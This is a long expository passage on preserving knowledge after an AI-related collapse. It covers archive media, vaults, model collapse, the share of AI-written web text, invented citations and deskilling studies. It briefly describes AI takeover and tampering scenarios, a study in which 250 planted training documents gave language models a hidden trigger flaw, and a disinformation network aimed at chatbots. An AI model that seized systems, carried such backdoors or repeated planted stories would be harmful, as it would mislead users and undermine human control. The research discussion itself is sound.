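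Brand quotes the computer designer Danny Hillis, who thought the present might be a blank to future historians because people record nearly everything on media that won't outlast them. Microsoft Research makes a similar argument for storing data on glass, saying that tapes and hard drives degrade within decades.

Rosenthal thinks this emphasis on the medium is a mistake. Decay is only one threat to an archive, and a plate that lasts 10,000 years is no safer than a cheap disk from fire, theft or a staff member's error. In June 2021, someone at North Carolina State's libraries accidentally deleted 35 TB of special collections along with the only backup, according to *Digital Preservation Storage Systems*. Rosenthal prefers an approach called LOCKSS ("lots of copies keep stuff safe"), in which many institutions keep cheap, unreliable copies in different places and replace the ones that fail.

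He also doubts that durable media will find enough buyers, since few customers pay to store data they hardly use. In *Data Storage Trends*, a presentation from IBM, which sells tape, Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026) see technical and economic hurdles for every new storage technology. They conclude that nothing will replace tape, disk and flash within ten years, according to *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (DSHR, 2026).

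Regular copying can make data last far longer than the disks that hold it. Suppose three disks hold the same data, and each has a 5% chance of failing in any year. If staff replace failed disks with new copies at the end of each year, they lose the data only if all three fail in the same year. The chance of that is 1 in 8,000 each year, so the data have a 98.8% chance of lasting a century. Without replacements, the chance is 1.8%.

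Adding a 0.2% yearly risk of a common-cause failure, such as an intruder with the right password deleting all three copies, lowers the chance of lasting a century to 81%, even with perfect upkeep. An AI that had broken into the network could be such an intruder, which is a good reason to keep some copies on media that nobody can rewrite. Rosenthal uses write-once DVDs for certain backups because an attacker could destroy them but not alter them.

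Both sides can be right, because they are thinking of different futures. Copying works better while people have power, spare drives and staff. Once they lose these, durability matters, and how much depends on how long the interruption lasts compared with the life of the medium. If AI providers failed, ordinary computers would keep making copies and little would be lost. A shutdown of a few months would not harm most disks, though Dell recommends powering up its flash drives every two and a half months. After a takeover attempt that destroyed the chip factories, survivors might have working computers for ten or twenty years. Even the program that starts a computer is usually stored in flash memory, which makers commonly rate for about 20 years.

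They would do well to spend that time printing. At 30 pages a minute, an office printer could print a thousand 300-page books in about a week of continuous work, using 150,000 sheets of paper. In the interviews that 80,000 Hours collected, Dartnell asks whether a society could be designed to "fail gracefully", so that it doesn't fall too far before it begins to recover. A printer and a stock of paper in every surviving town would be a cheap way to limit the loss of books.

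Survivors might learn less than they expect from the disks in an abandoned data centre. Large archives split each file into coded pieces across many disks, so that no data is lost if one disk fails, and they encrypt sensitive material. A single disk might therefore hold only unreadable fragments of a million files. Rosenthal warns that an encryption key is a weak point even in normal times, because losing it means losing the whole archive.

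File formats cause trouble too. Tadic (2026), in *Digital Preservation Storage Media Requirements*, notes that a medium might be sound in 500 years while the files on it are unusable. Archivists have to find old files, convert them to newer formats and keep track of every version, so Tadic concludes that digital preservation "can't be 'store and ignore'". Survivors of a collapse would have to leave their files untended, which makes plain text and simple images the safest choice for them.

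### The Arctic World Archive

Piql opened the Arctic World Archive in 2017 in a disused coal mine near Longyearbyen, a few hundred metres from the seed vault. Depositors from more than 30 countries have paid to keep film there. BBC's *Visit the Arctic vault holding back-ups of great works* describes a shipping container stacked with reels 300 metres inside the mountain. As at the seed vault, permafrost would keep the film frozen if the power failed. In February 2026 more than 25 organizations, including UNESCO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, made the largest deposit so far, according to Arctic World Archive's *Largest deposit on Svalbard* (2026).

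The software company GitHub keeps a copy of the world's open-source code in the same mine. Its 2020 snapshot is 21 TB and fills 186 reels, according to IFLScience's *An Apocalypse-Proof Arctic Vault Has Just Received 21 Trillion Bytes Of Code*.

Survivors would first have trouble reaching the vault. Rosenthal, who did a geological survey on Svalbard in 1969, notes that they couldn't fly in and would face 591 miles of stormy sea from the Norwegian port of Tromsø. They would then need a scanner and a computer. Piql prints a guide on the film that people can read with a magnifier, but its decoding instructions are useless without a computer. Rosenthal regards the code vault as a publicity stunt, and he is surely right for a society that has lost its computers.

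It could be extremely useful after other AI disasters. If an AI had tampered with software everywhere, engineers who still had ships, scanners and computers would want a copy of the code made before the tampering, in a form that nobody could have altered over a network.

Many of the archive's other contents are cultural, including manuscripts from the Vatican Library, a scan of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, and a dance film from Kristiansund. Arctic World Archive's *Deposited data in 2026* (2026) lists the film alongside material on the international treaty on crop genetics. These items are worth preserving, but few would help anyone restart a water supply.

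### Glass, nickel and a bar in San Francisco

Project Silica has no archive that the public could use. Microsoft finished the research in 2025, and Black describes the laser as the only obstacle to a commercial product. Rosenthal has doubts about durable media, but he thinks Silica has the best chance of the new technologies because the plates are cheap and survive neglect. A survivor who found a plate would need to build a microscope system and work out the code, probably without instructions. The technology would suit a society that had already recovered most of its computing.

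The Long Now Foundation, which Brand co-founded, has two very different collections. One is the Rosetta Disk, a nickel disc about 7.5 cm across that holds 13,000 pages on more than 1,500 languages. The writing around the edge starts at a size anyone can read and shrinks as it spirals inwards, to prompt whoever finds it to look closer. Reading the pages requires a microscope that magnifies about 650 times, but no computer. The disc could help people in the distant future decipher other archives, but it contains no instructions for growing food.

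Long Now's other collection, the Manual for Civilization, is a library of ordinary books at the Interval, its bar in San Francisco. Long Now planned about 3,500 volumes, many of them practical. Paper books in an earthquake zone are unlikely to last 10,000 years, but in the first decades after a collapse, anyone nearby who could read English could walk in and use them, which is true of hardly any other store described here.

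Memory of Mankind stores texts and pictures on ceramic tablets in an Austrian salt mine. In *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022) raise the problem that survivors who have never heard of stores on Earth may not find them for a long time. Memory of Mankind gives contributors small ceramic tokens that show where the mine is, which is a sensible answer to this problem.

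### Archives on the Moon

Ezell and colleagues propose a data store on the Moon for people who would already be living there. It would hold 30 million books, 84.5 million journal articles, half a million films, genetic data on known species and recent satellite images, a total of about 10.7 petabytes. Engineers would load it before launch and then update it by laser. A link of 622 megabits per second, which NASA has demonstrated, could carry all new books, articles and films, but not all new satellite images. The store would also record the events that led up to the disaster, like an aircraft's black box.

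The equipment wouldn't need to last for millennia, because the settlers could maintain and replace it. But no such settlers exist, and Ezell and colleagues accept that the plan depends on whether a settlement could support itself without Earth. A live laser link could also carry false data to the Moon, which the system could guard against by keeping older versions that no later transmission could overwrite.

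An archive may already be on the Moon. In 2019 the Arch Mission Foundation sent a stack of 25 thin nickel discs there on the Israeli lander Beresheet, which crashed. The foundation believes the discs survived the impact. The first few carry tiny pictures of pages, including instructions for reading the digital data on the others. Survivors on Earth would need a space programme to collect the discs.

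Elon Musk suggested storing archives of perhaps all human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space in an interview with the American magazine *Tablet* on 1 December 2026. Amoussou (2026), in *Elon Musk imagine une stratégie pour préserver le savoir de l’humanité*, lists the dangers Musk had in mind as world war, a major catastrophe and an AI that people can no longer control.

Perfil's *El curioso plan de Elon Musk para guardar todo el saber humano* (2026) reports that Musk proposed records carved in stone or something similar, but InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026) reports that he did not explain what medium he would use, how it would last or how later generations would access it. Musk's main example was that western Europe forgot Roman engineering and spent centuries in the mud. InternetUA considers this too simple, because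 crafts and engineering continued to develop in parts of Europe and beyond.

A stone tablet on Mars would be safe from almost anything that happened on Earth, including a hostile AI, at least until the AI could build rockets. But any society able to fetch the tablet would already have relearned most of what people need to rebuild, so its value would be mainly historical unless a colony was there to use it.

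### What to put in an archive

At 2 megabytes each, the 30 million books on Ezell and colleagues' list would fit on 30 plates of borosilicate glass or about 530 reels of Piql's film. Storing that many books is now less of a problem than helping survivors find the right page, although paper archives still have room for only a selection.

Dartnell's *The Knowledge* (2014) selects information that helps people discover or produce other things. With a kiln and a few sentences of chemistry, for example, people could make lime for several trades. Heating limestone to about 900°C drives off carbon dioxide and leaves quicklime, which turns into slaked lime when water is added. Builders can use slaked lime in mortar, and farmers can use it to treat acid soil. Mixed with soda from the ashes of certain seaside plants, it yields caustic soda, which soap-makers and paper-makers need. Dartnell also stresses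 general ideas, such as germ theory and the scientific method, that would let people discover what the book leaves out.

The price of this approach is detail. A book of ordinary length can explain why a process works, but it can't give every temperature and every common mistake. Dartnell also writes for people starting with very little, whereas survivors of many AI disasters would have farms and workshops and might be looking for the wiring diagram of one particular pump. (Whether an archive should also include research on AI is a separate dispute.)

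Copies of Wikipedia cover far more subjects. Kiwix, a free program, lets people download the English edition with pictures (a little over 100 gigabytes) and read it on a phone without an internet connection. Schools and clinics without internet access already use such copies. But Wikipedia's rules exclude instruction manuals. Its article on nitric acid describes the industrial process but not how to build the plant, so an offline library also needs textbooks, repair guides and medical handbooks.

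A small language model is another way to pack reference knowledge into a few gigabytes. It can answer questions in plain words, translate, and help someone who doesn't know the technical term to look up. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies to measure how many facts they could hold. They found a limit of about two bits of knowledge per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model). They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could in principle hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

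Real models fall far short of that limit. A model reached it only when it had been trained on each fact about 1,000 times, and rare facts don't appear that often. Storing each parameter in four bits, as people often do to fit a model onto a laptop, cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. On SimpleQA, a test of short and deliberately obscure factual questions, the version of Google's Gemma 3 (2025) with 4 billion parameters answered 4% correctly and the one with 27 billion answered 10%. Newer models may do better, but survivors would sometimes need obscure facts, and a model tends to give wrong answers, such as an incorrect drug dose, as fluently as right ones.

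Power is a smaller obstacle. A laptop that draws 50 watts while running a model could work for about eight hours on a day's output from a 100-watt solar panel, and a phone showing Wikipedia needs a small fraction of that power. The safest way to use the model is to have it suggest which page to open, then read the page itself. After an AI disaster, though, many people might refuse to trust any model.

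### Attempts to rebuild technology from instructions

An archive is useful only if people can act on it, and there have been few real trials of this. The most encouraging trial comes from hobbyists. In the early 1980s the American machinist David Gingery published a series of books on making a metal workshop from scrap. The reader builds a charcoal furnace, melts aluminium, casts the parts of a lathe, and uses the lathe to help make the other machines. Many readers have done it. They bought motors and bolts, and could check each part before going on to the next.

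Thomas Thwaites, a design student in London, had a much harder time starting from raw materials. In 2008 he set out to copy a £3.94 toaster. He first tried to smelt iron by following a sixteenth-century book on metallurgy, but the metal shattered under the hammer. A second attempt, in a microwave oven, produced a small usable piece. The finished toaster cost £1,187.54 and worked for about five seconds before its heating element melted. One amateur's failure is weak evidence of what a determined town could do, but Thwaites also had shops, trains and expert advice that survivors would lack.

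Professionals with good documents can fail as well. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser in the early 1970s. He found no one who had succeeded from published papers alone. The scientists who got their lasers to work had visited or talked to someone who already had one.

Sometimes nobody ever knew the crucial fact. When the United States tried to resume making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, it had few records of the process, and most of the original workers had left. The new batches were faulty at first. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* reported in 2009 that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential, and that the modern process removed it. The original workers hadn't realized the impurity mattered, so even perfect notes would have left it out.

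These cases suggest that instructions work best when readers have salvaged parts and can see at each step whether they have made a mistake, as when making a lathe from scrap. Building a chip factory fits that description less than almost any other project.

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered to pay for "civilizational recovery drills". Teams would try to rebuild key industrial technologies with only the tools and knowledge survivors would have. A related proposal was to bury containers of basic machines with written instructions, after testing prototypes on people with different skill levels until at least 10% of trials succeeded. FTX went bankrupt that November, and nobody appears to have run a full drill since.

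A small test of an archive would not cost much. Organizers could give ten volunteers a scrapyard, hand tools, a copy of one archive and a month to get a wrecked generator running or make sulfuric acid safely. Observers would record each point where the instructions failed. A second team could attempt the same task with one experienced technician and no archive. Comparing the two teams' results would give some idea of how to divide a refuge's budget between books and people.

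## Experiments and measurements on corrupted records

Even if no books are missing, a library can lose much of its value if some pages are wrong and readers can't tell which, because they then have reason to doubt all of them. Technical instructions suffer most because they have many steps. If 2% of pages, scattered at random, contain a serious error, a 20-page set of instructions has a 67% chance of having no serious errors. If 5% of pages contain one, the chance falls to 36%.

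People normally catch such errors by asking someone who has done the job or checking a second book. But experienced people retire, and a second book is no help if its author copied from the first.

### Models trained on other models' output

*Model collapse* is the loss of quality and variety in AI models trained on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the first full account of it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into short blocks and had the model write a continuation of each, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations.

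The researchers measured the damage by *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. Training on the real articles had brought it down from 115 to 34. It rose in later generations trained without real articles, and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. When the team kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, the models got only slightly worse. In one example, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

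Rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in one document out of 10,000, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 new documents, the chance that none of them contains the fact is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

A model trained only on the new documents cannot learn information missing from them. The treatment for an unusual poisoning is much more likely to be lost this way than instructions for boiling an egg.

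Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that old web data remains available when new models come out. They trained a series of language models, ranging from 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories, and either replaced the dataset with each model's stories or added those stories to all the earlier data. Replacement made successive models steadily worse, while accumulation kept their error steady or lowered it. Dataset size did not fully explain the difference, because models trained on equally large but wholly synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly.

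The team also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. Let E be the error of the first model. After n generations,

with replacement, error = n × E

with accumulation, error ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E < 1.65 × E

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original in the first case and at most 1.64 times in the second. In the second case, each new model still adds mistakes, but they make up an ever smaller share of the growing body of data.

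This result is reassuring about average quality but less so about rare knowledge. When the experiment was repeated with pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the models stopped drawing details such as glasses. The language models were also tiny by current standards. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment tested whether keeping the first dataset helps, whether or not people wrote it.

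Later theory mostly supports the reply. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast, though only in fairly artificial examples. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that complete replacement leads to collapse in a simplified setting, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes that outcome.

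Xie and Hu (2026) are more pessimistic, concluding in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that a collapsed model can hardly ever recover. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Under the strictest, any increase in error counts as collapse, while under another the error has to grow without limit. Two teams disagreed about whether the same graph showed that a model had collapsed or that collapse had been avoided. In the graph, the error of an image model doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

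Schaeffer and colleagues think that the catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic experiments, but that the loss of rare material is a real danger. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study, so this view isn't neutral, but it fits the evidence that commercial models have kept improving since 2022 while AI text spread across the web. Using several different models may reduce the loss of rare material, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) found.

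The practical lesson for archivists is to keep the originals. A library that used AI to summarize, translate or modernize its books and then discarded them would recreate the conditions of the replacement experiment.

### How much of the web is machine-made?

The largest recent measurement covers 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

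AI text appeared on 29.5% of .com pages, but on only about 6% of pages from American government and university domains. It was also less common on the most heavily linked sites (11.6%) than on the least linked ones (27.5%). Anyone with limited storage could therefore avoid much of it by saving government, university and well-known reference sites first.

Other teams got very different figures. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages. Graphite, which sells advice on how to rank well in search engines, puts the AI-written share of new articles at 50% in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, with little change since early 2025. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) classified about 35% of newly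 published websites as AI-written or AI-assisted.

| Study | What the team sampled | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All web pages with enough text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT | July 2026 | Over a third |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |
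| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |

New pages naturally contain more AI text than a mixture of new and old ones. That doesn't explain the gap between the first two rows, since both teams sampled Common Crawl and used the same detection program, Open Pangram. The Pew team reported the share of pages that the program flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for its mistakes. The basic correction is

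true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

The program flagged about 1% of .com pages from January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, so its false-alarm rate is around 1%. For English text, the lowest value Visokay and colleagues estimate for the denominator is 0.58. Using it would raise Pew's 10% to about 16%, half of the 33% they estimate for English-only pages. The rest of the gap may come from different thresholds for calling a page AI-edited or different choices of pages. For other languages the denominator is only 0.37, so the correction nearly triples the raw figure. The share of AI-edited pages is much less certain than the direction of its trend.

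Even the highest of these numbers is well below what some people feared. A 2022 Europol report, cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), predicted that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. More importantly, AI text can be correct. Dolezal and colleagues found that the spread of AI text was associated with a narrower range of meanings and a more cheerful tone, but they found no statistically significant evidence that it made the web less accurate. They studied the web in general, so their result is weak evidence about a specialized subject where a few wrong pages could do harm.

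### Small Wikipedias, invented citations and planted stories

Wikipedia's smaller language editions come closest to a natural replacement experiment. In September 2025, the journalist Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* that people who spoke no Greenlandic had written nearly all of the Greenlandic edition, often with machine translation. One article gave the population of Canada as 41. The edition's manager, Kenneth Wehr, asked Wikipedia to close it. Volunteers for four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The volunteers know the languages, but they did not make systematic counts. Wikipedia is one of the largest sources of online text in many small languages, so developers train translation programs on it, and the programs' mistakes can return to Wikipedia in new articles.

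Invented citations are easier to count, because a cited article either exists or doesn't. For *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, the team checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed that 30, in 14 papers, were invented. At the field's main American conference, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two much larger counts. In the first, published in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them. The share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. For the second count, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that about 146,900 invented references entered four large collections of papers in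 2025.

Expert reviewers often miss invented citations. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports them in at least 53 papers at the AI conference NeurIPS 2025, about 1% of the total, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented citations at language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were at a single conference late in 2025.

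Invented references are still a very small share of all references, about one in 31,000 by the *Lancet* team's count. An invented reference suggests that nobody checked that part of the text, but it doesn't prove that the paper's own results are wrong. Other errors, such as a wrong temperature or dose, would be much harder to count.

Today a reader can expose a fake reference by searching a catalogue, but after a collapse, a missing article might be fake or have burned with the library that held it. *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save* (Cohen, 2026) describes scholarship as a web of references that readers follow to see how an author reached a conclusion. Following them can now also require data, software and AI assistants that libraries don't yet know how to preserve.

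People plant some false material on purpose. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents in its training data were enough to give a language model a hidden flaw, in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The flaw only made the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase, so the experiment didn't show that 250 documents can teach a model a false fact.

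The best-known real case is a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda, which published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently aimed more at chatbots than at people. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false stories from the network and found that the chatbots repeated the stories a third of the time. That August, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported a much lower rate in the *Misinformation Review*, a Harvard journal. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% mentioned a Pravda site, mostly on subjects that reliable sources had hardly covered. NewsGuard had tested stories it knew the network was pushing, which would raise its figure. Planted stories seem to work best on subjects with few other sources, and there would be many such subjects if survivors had only scraps of the old web.

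### Collections from before generative AI

Text from before 2022 is valuable because hardly any of it was written by AI, much as steel from ships sunk before 1945 was valuable to physicists because it was free of radioactive fallout. Visokay and colleagues ran their AI-text detectors on 30 web snapshots from before 2022 and treated nearly everything the programs flagged as a false alarm, which gave them a baseline that nobody could make from pages written today.

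Printed books from before 2022, old copies of Wikipedia and the 2020 code collection in the Svalbard mine predate the widespread use of AI-generated text. They still contain plenty of human errors and some hoaxes, and they become more outdated every year. A medical library frozen in 2021, for example, lacks the 2024 trials in which two injections a year of the drug lenacapavir prevented nearly all HIV infections. It makes sense to seal the old collection and keep adding to a second one.

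The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco, holds the largest dated collection of web pages. It began in 1996 and had saved 806 billion pages by 2023, according to *The Archive Query Log* (2023). In October 2025 it passed a trillion.

Collecting has since become harder. Reddit began blocking most of the Archive's access in August 2025 because AI companies had been taking its posts from the archived copies. Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, reported in January 2026 that 241 news sites were blocking at least one of the Archive's crawlers, many of them for similar reasons. Nieman Lab had earlier found that the Archive saved 87% fewer snapshots of 100 news homepages between May and October 2025 than in the first months of the year, after what the Archive called a breakdown in some of its projects. The Archive also spent two years defending a lawsuit in which record companies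 sought nearly $700 million. The two sides settled in September 2025.

A web page that nobody saves can change without leaving evidence. In *The Fight for the Public Record*, a September 2026 episode of the podcast Future Knowledge, librarians discuss how quickly government websites, scientific datasets and health guidance can be altered or removed. If the Internet Archive has the only old copy of a page, only the Archive's security and lawyers protect that copy.

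### Proving that a file hasn't changed

The date on a computer file is easy to fake, so archives use *cryptographic hashes*. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called its hash. Changing one letter of a book produces a different hash, and with a secure function nobody can find a second text with the same hash. If an archivist records a book's hash in 2021 and computes the same hash from the file in 2041, the text has not changed.

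The recorded hash must be stored where an intruder can't change it. Since 1995, the company Surety has published hashes of its customers' records in the classified pages of the *New York Times*. To backdate a document, a forger would have to alter old newspapers in libraries around the world.

Hashes are nearly useless without a computer. In 2014 the engineer Ken Shirriff did one round of SHA-256, a common hash function, with pencil and paper in 16 minutes and 45 seconds. At that speed, hashing a 300-page book would take about 19 years of nonstop work. Survivors without computers would do better to compare two printed copies side by side.

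A *digital signature* adds proof of who vouched for a file. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. It works only while nobody can calculate the secret key from the public one, which depends on mathematical problems that people believe to be hard.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and they are keeping their methods secret. The newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers are unaffected, but the announcement does not name the algorithms that are affected, so an archive that uses an older signature scheme can't tell whether its signatures are at risk. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always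 been there. If a signature scheme turned out to have one, every record ever signed with it would become doubtful, because a forger could produce a signature that seemed to date from 2010.

Newer signature schemes can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that considerably weakens HAWK, a proposed scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No working system used HAWK yet. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check this kind of attack by running the code on a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether the code recovers the keys.

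An archive can protect itself by signing each record twice, with schemes based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. Two current American standards would make such a pair, since one relies on lattice problems and the other only on hash functions. Archivists should also re-sign old records with a new scheme while the old one is still secure, to prove that the records existed before anyone could forge them. Publishing hashes in print is also a cheap safeguard, because a breakthrough in mathematics can't change a hash that a newspaper printed in 1995.

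None of these methods shows that a record is true. A dosage table with a valid signature may still contain a mistake that was there when it was signed.

### How libraries repair each other's copies

In the LOCKSS system, which began at Stanford University, each library runs a computer that holds its own copy of a journal. From time to time, one computer polls a sample of the others by sending them a random number. Each combines the number with its copy of the text and returns a hash of the result. Because the number is new every time, a library can't answer correctly with a hash it saved before its copy was damaged.

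If nearly all the answers agree with the caller's copy, nothing happens. If nearly all disagree, the caller replaces its copy with a good one. A split vote sets off an alarm, and people investigate. The designers limited the rate of polling so that an attacker can't make many changes quickly. Maniatis, Roussopoulos and colleagues (2003) simulated powerful attackers working over many years and found only a small chance that they could do irreparable damage before someone noticed.

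Suppose seven libraries each hold a copy, and each copy has a 10% chance of being corrupted, independently of the others. The chance that four or more are bad is

35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.27%.

Even this is pessimistic if the damage is random, because four damaged copies would all differ and wouldn't outvote three matching good ones. But an attacker would make the same change to all four.

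Now add a 5% chance of a common-cause failure that corrupts all seven at once, such as a malicious update to software that every library runs. The chance of a bad majority becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0027 ≈ 5.3%.

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Tripling the number of copies to 21 would lower the total risk only to 5.0%, while cutting the chance of the shared cause from 5% to 1% would lower it to about 1.3%. A library network therefore gains more from using different software and administrators than from signing up more members with the same set-up.

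The polls can't detect an error that was in the original. If a publisher sent all seven libraries the same article with an invented reference, their copies would all match, and if someone corrected one copy, the libraries would restore the invented reference.

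## Studies of skills lost through reliance on AI

If AI systems vanished, people would have to do the work those systems had been doing, however good their records were. Some would have let their skills lapse, and others would never have learned them because AI was already doing the work when they trained. The best experiments so far concern this second group.

### Skills that people never learned

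*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. It covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat program, and a third had a tutoring version that gave hints but not answers.

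During practice, the students with ordinary GPT-4 got grades 48% higher than the textbook group, and those with the tutoring version got grades 127% higher. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who had never had it, while the tutoring version largely prevented this gap. The students with ordinary GPT-4 had learned less in the first place, although people often cite the 17% as a case of lost skill.

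Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI users averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users finished slightly sooner, but the difference could be due to chance.

AI can also help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive maths hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though its gains did not differ significantly from those of the tutor group. The harm in the Turkish school probably came from letting students skip the thinking. All three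 experiments were short, so they don't show what happens to someone who trains with AI for years.

### Skills that people had and may have lost

The best-known evidence on experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but used it only on certain days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The share of these examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

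The study compared detection rates before and after the clinics introduced AI, but other things changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The team adjusted for patients' age and sex, but could not rule out that the doctors were more hurried or that the patients differed in other ways. On the days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the rate before the AI arrived. If the AI helped at all, something besides lost skill probably lowered detection.

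A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% without it. After the team adjusted for differences between patients, that final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate.

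This trial wasn't randomized either, since every doctor went through the three phases in the same order. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. One study is too little evidence to conclude that doctors lose their skills within months.

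Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 volunteers, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various aids. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, but only one avoided significant errors when navigating without the flight computer. When the researchers made all the airspeed readings wrong, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

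Nobody had tested these pilots before they came to rely on automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. An older experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe, did have a baseline. In 1971, researchers trained pilots to a set standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills had held up, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated. *Flying the Needles* (2016) compared 126 randomly selected airline pilots and found that their accuracy in flying landing approaches by hand varied with their practice and training. Random selection makes the sample more representative, but the pilots' employers had decided who got the practice.

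These results matter for recovery because working out what to do seems to be the first skill to fade, and survivors would need it most. A power station operator might remember how to open a breaker but no longer be able to work out which one to open.

### A model of capability and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, published a model in March 2026 that is meant to predict when reliance on AI becomes a trap. Let H be people's capability at some kind of work, from 0 to 1, and D the share of the work they delegate to AI. Then

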